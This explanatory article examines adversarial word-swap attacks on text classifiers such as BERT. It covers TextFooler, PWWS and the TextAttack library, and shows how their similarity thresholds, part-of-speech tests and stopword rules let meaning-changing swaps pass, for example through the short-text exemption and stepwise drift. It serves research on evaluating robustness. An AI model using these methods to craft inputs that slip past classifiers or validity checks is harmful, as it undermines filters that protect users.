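# Similarity thresholds and grammar checks as definitions of a valid text attack

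## What a text attack is and what would make it valid

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "not spam". Other classifiers sort news reports by topic, or film reviews into positive and negative. The classifier computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. Most of the classifiers in the research on attacks are neural networks trained on thousands of labelled texts, and they do well on ordinary texts. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers adapt to such tasks, labels about 86% of one-sentence film reviews correctly. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced a program called TextFooler, which replaced about one word in six in those reviews with a word of supposedly similar meaning. BERT's accuracy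 fell to 11.5%. How serious a failure this is depends on whether the altered reviews still mean what the originals meant.

An adversarial example is an altered input that makes a model change its answer even though, by some stated standard, the answer should stay the same. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a looser definition, which counts any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, even if it was not made by altering an ordinary input. But when a researcher alters a real text, a changed answer means little without a standard, because replacing a rave review with a hostile one would also count as a successful attack.

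In image recognition, where most of the early work took place, the standard comes almost for free. A digital image is a grid of numbers, so one can cap how far any of them may move. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the condition

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, and the left-hand side is the largest change at any single pixel. Their argument for a small ε is simple. Image files often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from darkest to brightest, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to a difference that the file cannot even hold. With ε at .007 they changed a network's classification of a photograph by an alteration too small to see. The canonical picture of this kind, which *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited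 Humans* (2018) reproduces, is a panda that the network relabels as a gibbon.

Even for images, the limit on how far pixels may change can rest on a judgement about readers rather than on the file format. For handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues let pixels change by a quarter of the full range, on the grounds that each pixel is in effect either ink or no ink and that people read the altered images without difficulty. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the pixel limit as a popular substitute for "visually indistinguishable", which is hard to define rigorously, but says that such distances do not adequately measure what people perceive as similar. Still, if the limit ε is small enough that no pixel changes noticeably, we can safely infer that the picture is the same.

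Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, as pixels can. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that people generally notice even a single altered word or character. There is also no standard measure of distance between texts comparable to pixel distance for images. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) write in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are "never entirely indistinguishable", although TextAttack, a software library of published attacks, now includes one that inserts invisible characters and replaces letters with look-alikes. Because other attacks make visible changes, they need a different test of validity, and the usual one is whether the meaning stays the same. Counting edits can't replace this test. Michel and colleagues note that without a check on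 meaning, "he's very friendly" would count as a legitimate alteration of "he's very adversarial", even though changing that one word reverses the meaning.

The practice of relying on software to check whether an altered text keeps its meaning developed in 2018. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) replaced words with close neighbours among word vectors (lists of numbers that place related words near one another) and used a language model to discard replacements that did not fit the context. *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) set numerical limits on how much an alteration could change a text's average word vector and its probability under a language model.

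### The four parts of an attack

Attacks of this sort have the same four parts: a goal, a transformation, a search method and a set of constraints. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the library of the same name, described 16 published attacks this way. The library's current documentation lists 24 in the same scheme.

An attack's goal is a condition that the model's output must meet. Most attacks are "untargeted", meaning that any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. The two kinds are the same when there are only two labels, as when a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

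The transformation produces altered versions of the text. In attacks that swap words, transformations differ mainly in where the replacement words come from. Some attacks use a thesaurus. Others blank out a word and use a language model such as BERT to predict words for the gap. TextFooler takes the 50 nearest words among counter-fitted word vectors, which are vectors adjusted so that listed synonyms lie close together and listed antonyms far apart. A word's candidate set is all the replacements an attack considers for it before applying any constraints.

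A search method is necessary because the possibilities multiply. A 20-word review with 50 candidates for each word has more than 10³⁴ altered versions. TextFooler cuts this down in a few steps:

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how much the classifier's score for the correct label drops. The words with the largest drops go first.
2. For the first word on the list, it tries each candidate that passes the constraints and queries the classifier with the result.
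3. If any of these texts changes the label, it keeps the one most similar to the original and stops.
4. If none does, it keeps the candidate that most reduces the score for the correct label and goes on to the next word.

Alzantot and colleagues instead search by keeping a population of 60 altered texts and recombining the most promising ones for up to 20 generations.

A constraint is a yes-or-no test on an original text and its altered version, and an attack may use only alterations that pass all its constraints. TextFooler has several. It leaves very common words such as "the" unchanged, each replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word, and the altered text must be similar enough to the original. To measure similarity, TextFooler uses a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a text into one fixed-length vector, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two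 texts' vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The distinction between transformations and constraints is not entirely clear, since a limit on the distance between word vectors also reduces the number of candidate replacements. TextAttack classifies that limit as a constraint.

Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on film reviews. One review read "Jagger, Stoppard and director Michael Apted deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride," and BERT labelled it positive. TextFooler changed three words, so that the three men now "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT labelled the result negative. This counts as a success under the attack's own rules. Two of the swaps are fairly easy to explain, since a motorbike is a kind of ride and "sappy" can be an unkind word for "romantic". It is harder to see why "baffling" replaced "riveting".

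### The formal condition

Jin and colleagues begin with what they want from an altered text, and people figure in it prominently. Human readers should still give it the same label, they should judge that it bears the same meaning as the original, and it should look natural and grammatical. Then comes the formal version. A "valid" adversarial example x′ of a text x has to satisfy

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and S(x, x′) ≥ ε

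where F is the classifier, S a function that gives a pair of texts a similarity score, and ε the lowest score allowed. The human readers have gone. In their place stands S, which in practice is software. This makes "valid" an awkward word, because a text can meet the condition and still mean something else, and a faithful paraphrase can miss it. The word is more useful for altered texts that really keep the meaning (or whatever else the attacker promised to keep), whether or not they pass.

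Morris and colleagues write the condition more generally, requiring a yes-or-no goal function to be true and the pair of texts to satisfy every constraint C₁, …, Cₙ. The similarity threshold is then one constraint among several. Kuleshov and colleagues instead put upper limits on differences, c(x, x′) ≤ γ, where c measures one or more kinds of difference and γ lists a limit for each. If c is the largest change at any pixel, this is the image condition. The text condition therefore has the same form as the image condition, with a different function in place of the pixel distance. But the case for a tiny ε in images rested on what a file can store, and no comparable fact about text determines where to set a similarity threshold.

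Someone has to choose the threshold ε, and the choice affects the attack success rate. This rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which an attack finds an alteration that passes its constraints and changes the model's answer. When ε is higher, fewer alterations pass, so the rate cannot rise if the attack searches exhaustively. In practice, it tends to fall. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), in which a large language model scores similarity from 1 to 10, calls the threshold a "knob" for trading attack success against closeness to the original.

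*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) applies TextAttack's constraints on meaning and grammar to the wording of test questions for large language models. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still describes attacks on classifiers as typically using constraints meant to preserve fluency and meaning.

### Four kinds of constraint

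An attacker might need to preserve more than meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four kinds and illustrate each with a flawed version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Kind of constraint | What it requires | An altered line that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
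| Grammaticality | The text stays grammatical | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | The characters stay mostly the same | Shall i conpp\$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | The text looks unaltered to a reader | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

A text can fail one of these requirements and pass another. The winter line is grammatical and only one word away from the original, but it changes the meaning. "Compares" is a grammatical error, but nobody would misunderstand it. The "gonna" line keeps the meaning and is recognizable as altered only because Shakespeare never used the word. The motorbike review appears in the same paper as a real violation of semantics.

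Which constraints matter depends on who is attacking and why. A student who disguises a plagiarised essay needs it to stay grammatical. People who swap illegal PDFs do not care whether the file looks altered, because the readers are complicit. Morris and colleagues adapt that case from Gilmer and colleagues, who describe pirates streaming a pay-per-view boxing match to viewers who will tolerate odd cropping as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues also distinguish a spammer who must get one particular message past a filter from one who can send any message that sells, and so has no original text to be faithful to. Requiring attacks to preserve meaning makes sense for the first spammer, and for researchers testing whether a classifier treats paraphrases alike, but not for every attacker.

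Even those researchers often treat preserving the meaning as the usual way to keep the correct label the same. But an attack that preserves one may change the other. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" may keep the meaning but changes the correct label. Kuleshov and colleagues allow that in some settings it is enough for people and the classifier to disagree about the label, even if the altered text is not an exact paraphrase.

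### Operational definitions, and what "sound" and "complete" mean

An operational definition defines a concept by the procedure for measuring it. The physicist Percy Bridgman made the idea famous, writing in 1927 that we mean by a concept "nothing more than a set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes his example of length. We measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light there and back. Bridgman concluded that these are strictly two concepts, which may share a name only because the procedures agree wherever both apply. "The altered text has the same meaning if this encoder scores the pair at ε or above" is also an operational definition, so by Bridgman's rule a different encoder would give a different concept of sameness of meaning.

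One can read such a definition strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, "same meaning" is nothing more than passing the test, so the test cannot be wrong, and the motorbike review means the same as the original because it passed. On the loose reading, the test is a practical stand-in for something we already understand, and it can be wrong about a given pair of texts. Researchers in this field clearly intend the loose reading. Jin and colleagues also asked people whether the altered texts kept their meaning, which would have been pointless on the strict reading. Michel and colleagues say outright that it makes sense to keep the definition of an adversarial example separate from any particular method of measuring similarity.

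On the loose reading, and in terms borrowed from logic, a constraint is sound if it accepts only altered texts that keep the meaning, and complete if it accepts all of them. Either property is easy to get alone, since a constraint that rejects every alteration is sound and one that accepts every alteration is complete, but neither constraint is useful to an attacker who has promised to preserve meaning. For the pixel limit, the equivalent requirement is that the altered image looks the same. The limit is sound when ε is small enough, but it is far from complete, because it rejects a photograph that someone has shifted slightly to the left.

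A complete constraint would have to accept this pair from the *TextAttack* paper: "perfect performance by the actor" and "spotless performance by the actor". A constraint that rejected the pair would be incomplete, no matter how many other paraphrases it accepted. A constraint is unsound if it accepts even one text whose meaning has changed.

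## Tests on single words: vector distance, part of speech and stopwords

An attack that swaps one word at a time can test each swap before it compares whole sentences. It might require the new word's vector to be close to the old word's, or require both words to be the same part of speech. Other rules depend only on the original text and limit which words, and how many, an attack may change. The film review that ended in a "surprisingly sappy motorbike" passed all of TextFooler's word-level tests, so it shows what each one lets through.

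### Distance between word vectors

Word vectors usually come from statistics about which words occur in similar contexts. Opposites can therefore get similar vectors, because people write about expensive and inexpensive restaurants in much the same terms. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found that the nearest neighbours of "east" in GloVe, a popular set of vectors, were "west", "north" and "south", and that "expensive" was close to "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Attacks still use GloVe to propose replacement words, as in Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*.

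Counter-fitting is a repair for finished vectors. It moves them so as to reduce the sum of three penalties, with distance defined as d(u, w) = 1 − cos(u, w):

- Antonyms repel. Each listed pair of antonyms adds max(0, 1 − d(u, w)). This is zero once the two vectors are at right angles (a cosine of 0), so nothing pushes them further apart than that.
- Synonyms attract. Each listed pair of synonyms adds d(u, w), which is zero only if the two vectors point the same way.
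- Old neighbours stay together. Each pair of words that started within a distance of 0.2 adds max(0, d_new − d_old). Drifting apart has a cost, and moving closer has none.

The penalties have equal weight, and the procedure takes less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards the nearest neighbours of "east" are "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly".

Mrkšić and colleagues' lists had only 31,828 pairs of synonyms, from a database of paraphrases, and 12,802 pairs of antonyms, from the same database and from WordNet, a hand-made dictionary that groups English words by sense. Their vocabulary had 76,427 words, so the average word had 0.83 listed synonyms. Nearly all of TextFooler's 50 candidates for a word must therefore be words that neither list pairs with it. They are close to it because they started close or because they moved along with a neighbour. This indirect movement corrected the vectors'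 overestimate of how similar "happiness" and "luck" are, though that pair was on neither list. It did not correct the overestimate for "bride" and "groom", and the neighbours of "British" came to include "London" and "BBC".

*Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) points out another weakness of the attract and repel penalties, which ignore how a pair of words relates to all other words. They don't require a synonym to end up closer than a merely related word. This matters because an attack takes whichever word is nearest.

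The test itself is simple. A swap passes if the cosine between the counter-fitted vectors of the old word and the new one reaches a threshold. Some attacks set a maximum distance instead, and for vectors of length 1 the two are interchangeable:

‖u − w‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖w‖² − 2u·w = 2 − 2cos(u, w)

Alzantot and colleagues consider only the 8 nearest neighbours of each word and set a limit of 0.5 on what they call Euclidean distance. TextAttack's code for this distance adds up the squared differences without taking the square root, so its limit applies to the squared distance. For unit vectors, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, so the cosine must be at least 0.75, an angle of at most about 41 degrees. (A limit of 0.5 on the distance itself would require a cosine of at least 0.875.) This identity would also explain why Alzantot and colleagues noticed no improvement when they tried cosine instead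 of Euclidean distance, since both put a word's neighbours in the same order.

TextFooler's released code requires a cosine of only 0.5, or 60 degrees, although the paper says 0.7. "Riveting" and "baffling" must therefore have a cosine of at least 0.5. The test is good at excluding listed antonyms, because counter-fitting pushes their cosines towards 0, but these two words are not antonyms. A film can be both, though replacing "riveting" with "baffling" in a review usually removes praise.

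A higher threshold excludes many more swaps. Morris and colleagues built a stricter version of TextFooler that requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between word vectors, along with a stricter sentence-encoder test and a grammar checker. It succeeded on 10.6% of one-sentence film reviews. Removing the word-vector test raised the success rate to 52.9%, while removing the sentence-encoder test raised it to 28.7%, so the word-vector test was responsible for most of the blocking. The success rate alone doesn't show how many of the blocked swaps were invalid.

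A word-vector test is a weaker check on an attack that uses the same vectors to choose its candidate words. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) added a word-vector threshold to four attacks. Before a further post-processing step, TextFooler was by far the most successful, which they explain by the fact that only TextFooler takes its candidates from the same vectors that the test uses. The test is an independent check on candidates that come from BERT, but in TextFooler it can only remove the most distant words from a list that the vectors themselves produced. If the vectors place "baffling" too close to "riveting", the same error puts the word on the list and lets it pass the test.

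By default, TextAttack's vector distance test passes any swap in which either word has no vector. This doesn't affect TextFooler, whose candidates all have vectors, but a rare word that BERT proposes could pass without any check on its distance.

### Part of speech

Words with similar vectors do not always fit the same place in a sentence. After counter-fitting, "afford" is among the nearest neighbours of "expensive", but a verb cannot grammatically replace an adjective. Jin and colleagues added the part-of-speech test to keep the grammar mostly intact, which is a more modest aim than keeping the meaning.

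The test needs a tagger, a program that labels each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. The tagger has to use context because many English words can be more than one part of speech. NLTK's *Categorizing and Tagging Words*, a guide to a free language-processing toolkit, gives "ski" and "race" as examples. TextAttack's version of the test tags the swapped word together with up to four words before it and up to three after it. It does this once with the old word and once with the new one, then compares the two words' tags.

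Part-of-speech tags are coarse. Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags*, a widely used scheme, has 17 of them and describes adjectives as words that typically modify nouns and specify their properties. "Riveting" and "baffling" both fit that description, as do "romantic" and "sappy", and "ride" and "motorbike" are both nouns. So all three swaps in the review can match in part of speech even though they change the review from praise to complaint. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" nearly always share a part of speech, since they fill the same place in a sentence.

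Coarse tags also don't distinguish between forms of the same word. Jin and colleagues report one of their own errors, in which "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". They attribute it to "show" having several senses, one of which is to give evidence of something. But "testify" also has the wrong ending for the sentence, which a test that only requires a verb can't detect.

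TextFooler loosens the test further by letting nouns and verbs replace each other. When someone asked why on GitHub, a developer replied that a noun can sometimes replace the "-ing" form of a verb, or the reverse, and that there hadn't been time during the experiments to design finer rules. "Biking", for example, can be either a noun or a verb. But the rule can also let through sentences like "A man with headphones is motorcycle", which Jin and colleagues list among their grammatical errors. TextAttack also allows these swaps by default.

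The part-of-speech test also rejects some harmless swaps. "A wooden table" and "a wood table" mean the same thing, but "wooden" is an adjective and "wood" is a noun.

### Stopwords, repeats and caps

TextFooler leaves very common words, usually called "stopwords", unchanged. Jin and colleagues again give grammar as the reason for this rule, but their list also protects some meaning. The copy in TextAttack's version of TextFooler includes "not", "never", "no", "nothing" and "without", so an attack can't turn "not funny" into "very funny" by replacing the "not".

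"Hardly", "barely" and "few" are missing from the list. They have much the same effect as "not", but an attack may replace the "hardly" in "hardly funny" with any candidate that passes the other tests. The rule also applies only to the word being replaced, so it would not stop "rarely" from becoming "never". A sentence can also keep every stopword and still change its meaning, as the altered film review does, keeping its "a" and both instances of "and".

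The list also blocks harmless rewordings. It contains "almost" and "whole", so an attack can't change "almost two hours" to "nearly two hours" or "the whole film" to "the entire film". It contains both "toward" and "towards", so an attack can't replace the American spelling with the British one either.

Stopword lists vary. TextAttack uses NLTK's list instead of TextFooler's unless the user supplies one. Alzantot and colleagues say only that they exclude common articles and prepositions, such as "a" and "to", a description that would allow "not" to be replaced.

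TextAttack also has a rule against changing the same word twice, which prevents a word from drifting away from the original through repeated replacements. Some attacks compare each new word with the word currently in the text, which might already be a replacement. Without the rule, two steps of 41 degrees, each with a cosine of 0.75, can add up to almost 83 degrees, and the cosine between the original word and the final one is then only 0.125. At TextFooler's threshold of 0.5, two steps could reach a cosine of −0.5, so the final word could be further from the original than counter-fitting tries to push an antonym. Morris and colleagues include the rule in their version of the Alzantot attack, which compares each new word with the current text.

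Finally, some attacks cap the share of words they may change. TextAttack's documentation gives the example of a 20-word text, where a 10% cap allows two changes. TextAttack users can also set a minimum number of permitted changes, because a percentage may make little sense for a very short text. Alzantot and colleagues set the cap at 20% for film reviews and 25% for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They expected a higher cap to make more attacks succeed but produce worse texts. TextFooler has no cap. When Jin and colleagues used it against BERT on news reports, it replaced 22% of the words on average.

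Three of the motorbike review's 13 words are new, or 23%, which is over the first of Alzantot's caps and under the second. But "baffling" alone, only 8% of the text, would be enough to spoil the recommendation. The same percentages allow many more changes in a long review. The full-length film reviews that Jin and colleagues used average 215 words, and 20% of that is 43 words. A cap limits how many words an attack can change, but it can't be used to tell whether any particular change damages the text.

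### What the candidate sets contain

How much these tests have to catch depends on the candidates that reach them. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, sorted the candidates and swaps of several attacks by type. One of these attacks, PWWS, takes its replacements from WordNet. TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use* lists no constraints for it, so PWWS relies on WordNet alone to preserve meaning.

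The synonyms PWWS takes from WordNet can have the wrong meaning for the context, because WordNet gives a separate set of synonyms for each sense of a word and PWWS pools them. Chiang and Lee give the example of a review that reads "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and WordNet lists "commend" for that sense. "Recommend" can also mean to push for something, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home, and WordNet lists "urge" and "advocate" for that sense. PWWS treats all three as candidates, so it could change the review to "I highly urge it", which a pleased viewer would not write.

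To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee took 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT model that sorts news reports by topic. For each of the 26,600 words that PWWS had swapped, they used software to identify the sense of the original word and then checked the replacement against WordNet. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms in a wrong one. Another 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of its verb. In one wrong-sense swap, "lineage" replaced "blood", so a report that a scientist had analysed a politician's blood now said he had "analyzed his lineage". An appendix to the paper sorts the same number of swaps a little differently and gives similar figures, with 16.2% in the right sense and 73.2% in a wrong one.

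Counter-fitted vectors and BERT do worse by this measure. Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had changed in its attacks on the same kind of model, collected 30 candidates for each word in three ways, and counted the types. These are the averages per set of 30:

| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
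|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, with the original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, with the original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Each set of counter-fitted neighbours contains an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, so an attack would have to go through four or five sets to find one. The sets contain no antonyms, which counter-fitting is designed to exclude. The BERT candidates, which come from predicting words that fit the context, do contain a few antonyms.

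TextFooler's constraints seem to do little to separate good candidates from bad ones. Chiang and Lee also classified the 49,510 swaps that TextFooler made in its successful attacks on BERT, all of which had passed its word-vector, part-of-speech and sentence-encoder tests. Of these, 0.8% were right-sense synonyms, compared with 0.7% in the sets of 30 neighbours. This isn't a clean measurement of the filters, since TextFooler draws on 50 neighbours and then picks whichever word does most harm to the classifier's score. Still, if the filters removed most of the bad candidates, the share should have risen much more. TextFooler changed one headline about a "Second Private Team" planning a human spaceflight to "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline for Hummanitarian Spaceflight".

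### Whether a threshold can find the synonyms

TextFooler's threshold may just be too low. Chiang and Lee tested whether any threshold on word vectors would work. For the words that TextFooler had changed, they gathered right-sense synonyms and several kinds of bad replacement. They computed the cosine between each of these and the original word, then measured how well it separates the right-sense synonyms from each kind of bad replacement.

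Chiang and Lee's measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. For any threshold, precision is the share of words scoring above it that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of all right-sense synonyms that score above it. Lowering the threshold raises recall but tends to let in more bad words, which lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives the curve, and the area under it is 1 if every right-sense synonym scores above every bad word. They put random guessing at 0.5, which is correct when there are as many right-sense synonyms as bad words.

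| Right-sense synonyms against | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random frequent words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The result for antonyms is excellent but partly circular. Chiang and Lee took their antonyms from WordNet, and Mrkšić and colleagues had already used WordNet's antonyms to push the vectors apart. The 0.980 therefore mostly confirms that counter-fitting separated the pairs it was given. It is weaker evidence about words that reverse a verdict without being listed as opposites, such as "riveting" and "baffling".

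The 0.627 for wrong-sense synonyms is not much better than guessing, which is unsurprising because each word has a single vector regardless of its meaning in context. The cosine between "recommend" and "urge" is the same in a film review as in a travel warning, so a threshold that accepts the swap in one must accept it in the other.

With other forms of the same word, the area falls below 0.5. "Recommends" and "recommendation" tend to lie closer to "recommend" than its real synonyms do, so raising the threshold removes the synonyms first. This seems to have happened in the stricter version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues built. In Chiang and Lee's samples of its output, a "Recall Vote" in Venezuela became a "Recall Voted" and the "world oil market" became the "world oil marketed". Both swaps met the cosine threshold of 0.9, the part-of-speech test allowed them because it exempts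 noun-verb swaps, and the grammar checker missed them.

All of these figures rely on WordNet to judge which swaps are valid. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that its entries contain occasional mistakes, and that even a right-sense synonym may not suit the words around it, as in "I highly commend it", which is a little stiff. They treat synonymy in WordNet as a minimum requirement for a valid swap, which is too strict in some cases. Many readers would take "I highly advocate it" as an endorsement, although WordNet lists "advocate" under the wrong sense. "Vehicle" can often replace "car", but it is a broader term, not a synonym. The software that identifies senses can also make mistakes, which may cause a good swap to be counted as bad or a bad one as good.

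The largest category, "everything else", is the least certain because Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge the 27 out of 30 neighbours that fell under it. Some of those may be acceptable replacements. Chiang and Lee print the full set of neighbours for a few words. The 30 counter-fitted neighbours of "team" include "squad" and "group", but also "appliance", "chore" and "computer".

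## Sentence-encoder similarity: what the score measures and what it misses

A test on single words can't show whether "urge" fits a film review or a travel warning, because that depends on the rest of the sentence. Many attacks therefore also compare the text before and after each swap. Most of the attacks that Chiang and Lee reviewed do this with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a free pair of models from Google.

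### From a text to a vector

Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Sentence Encoder*, describe two variants. Both take an English text, put it into lower case, split it into words and produce a list of 512 numbers. The slower and usually more accurate variant is a transformer, the type of neural network that BERT also uses. It works in three steps:

1. It gives each word a vector.
2. It adjusts each vector in the light of all the other words and their order, so "ride" can end up with one vector in a film review and another in a bus timetable.
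3. It adds the adjusted vectors together, number by number, and divides the result by the square root of the number of words.

The other variant looks up a vector for each word and for each pair of neighbouring words, averages them all, and passes the average through a neural network. It gets information about word order only from the pairs. It is faster than the transformer because its computing time grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the transformer's grows with the square of the length.

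Cer and colleagues trained each variant on several tasks at once. One was to predict sentences from their neighbours in running text, and another was to match a conversational remark with its reply. The texts came from Wikipedia, news sites, question-and-answer pages and discussion forums. A third task used pairs of sentences that people had labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. None of these tasks required the model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, although the labelled contradictions come fairly close.

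For two texts with vectors u and v, the formula for the cosine is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cer and colleagues convert this to angular similarity, which is one minus the angle (in radians) divided by π:

sim(u, v) = 1 − arccos(cos(u, v)) / π

Cosine and angular similarity both fall as the angle between two vectors grows, so they rank pairs of texts in the same order, and a threshold on one can be converted into a threshold on the other. At right angles, the cosine is 0 and the angular similarity is 0.5. At half a radian, about 29 degrees, they are 0.878 and 0.841. Cer and colleagues found that angular similarity performed better on average, but that can only be due to the spacing of the scores, which makes no difference to a yes-or-no test.

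### Similar is not the same

The usual evidence that these scores track meaning is their correlation with human ratings in the STS Benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent). On the 1,379 test pairs, Cer and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.782 for the transformer and 0.719 for the averaging variant. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores and ratings rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship. Squaring the correlations shows that a linear fit to the scores accounts for 61% of the variation in the ratings for the transformer and 52% for the averaging variant.

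Morris and colleagues cite the 0.782 figure when they describe TextFooler's similarity test. The lower figure may be more accurate for many published attacks, because TextAttack loads a later version of Cer and colleagues' averaging variant by default, unless the user requests a larger model.

Even a high correlation would not show that a threshold can pick out texts with the same meaning. The benchmark includes pairs ranging from unrelated to equivalent, so an encoder can do well by giving low scores to sentences about different things. An attack produces only pairs of texts that are identical except for a few words. Nearly all of these pairs belong at the top of the scale, and the threshold must separate those in which the meaning changed from those in which it didn't. An encoder that does well on the benchmark may still be useless for this.

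People's similarity ratings are also a poor substitute for judgements of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two sentences "similar" because they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. They mention a version of BERT that scores 0.865 on the same benchmark after training for it, but even an encoder that reproduced the ratings perfectly would give such pairs the same high scores.

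### Why one word hardly moves the vector

Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, notes that a single swap has less and less effect on the similarity score as the text gets longer. A simplified encoder shows why. Suppose that it only adds up word vectors, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. An attack replaces k of the n words, and each new vector has a cosine of c with the one it replaces and is at right angles to all the others. The product of the old and new sums is then n − k + kc, and each sum has length √n, so

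cos(u, v) = (n − k + kc) / n = 1 − (k/n)(1 − c)

If the new word is unrelated to the old one, c is 0. One such swap gives a cosine of 0.933 in a text of 15 words, 0.974 in a text of 39 and 0.995 in a film review of 215. With a threshold of 0.878, an attacker could replace 26 words of the review with unrelated ones and still pass. These figures are only a guide, because a real encoder does more than add word vectors, and real word vectors are not at right angles to each other. But the score depends on the share of words that changed and how far their vectors moved, and neither measures how much the words matter to the message.

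The common remedy is to compare only the words around the swap. TextFooler encodes the new word and up to seven words on each side, a window of up to 15 words, and compares it with the same stretch of the other text. In the simplified encoder, a window with one unrelated word still passes a threshold of 0.878, but a window with two fails because the cosine drops to 0.867. The window therefore makes the test about as strict for a long review as for a short one. Not every attack uses a window. Chiang and Lee list BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to generate replacement words, as comparing whole texts.

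Using a window also has drawbacks. Morris chose to encode whole texts because the encoder was trained on full inputs, whereas a window often begins and ends mid-sentence. A window may also leave out the words that determine what a swap means. In a long review, changing "the first one" to "the second one" may reverse the recommendation, depending on which film the reviewer praised three sentences earlier.

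Another limitation of TextAttack's code is that it centres the window on only one newly changed word, and its programmers note that it still needs to handle several. This does not affect an attack that tests one swap at a time, but if an attack changes two distant words in a single step, the window covers only one of them.

### Short texts

The window creates a problem for texts with fewer than 15 words, so TextAttack's version of TextFooler exempts them from the similarity check. Whatever the encoder's output, it gives each of these texts a similarity score of 1, which passes any threshold.

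The review that ended in a "surprisingly sappy motorbike" has 13 words, so under this rule the sentence-encoder test could not have rejected any of its three swaps. Only the word-level tests would have checked their meaning. This is an inference from the published code, but there is also some evidence that the exemption goes back to the original attack. BAE, a later attack that takes its replacements from BERT, keeps most of TextFooler's settings. TextAttack's code for BAE quotes an email in which one of BAE's authors explains that the threshold dropped to 0.1 for texts shorter than the window, which meant "almost always accepting the new text".

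The exemption removes the test from short texts, where it would be most sensitive because each word makes up a larger share of the text. Even so, the test might not have caught the motorbike. If the simplified encoder used the same vectors as TextFooler's word-level test, which requires a cosine of at least 0.5, three swaps in 13 words would leave a cosine of at least 1 − (3/13)(0.5) = 0.885, just above a threshold of 0.878.

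The exemption for short texts rarely affects the news reports that Chiang and Lee studied, which average about 39 words. But it covers many one-sentence film reviews and tweets, so a paper that lists a sentence-encoder threshold among its constraints may have reported successful attacks that were never checked against it.

### Comparing with the previous text

The formal condition for a valid adversarial example, S(x, x′) ≥ ε, compares the altered text with the original. An attack that changes one word at a time can instead compare each new text with the one from the step before. The threshold then limits how much the text changes at each step, but not how far the final text is from the original.

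TextFooler's code lets each step turn the vector by up to 0.5 radians. Three steps of that size in the same direction turn it by 1.5 radians, leaving it almost at right angles to the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.07. Each step passes the check, but the final vector would fail a direct comparison with the original.

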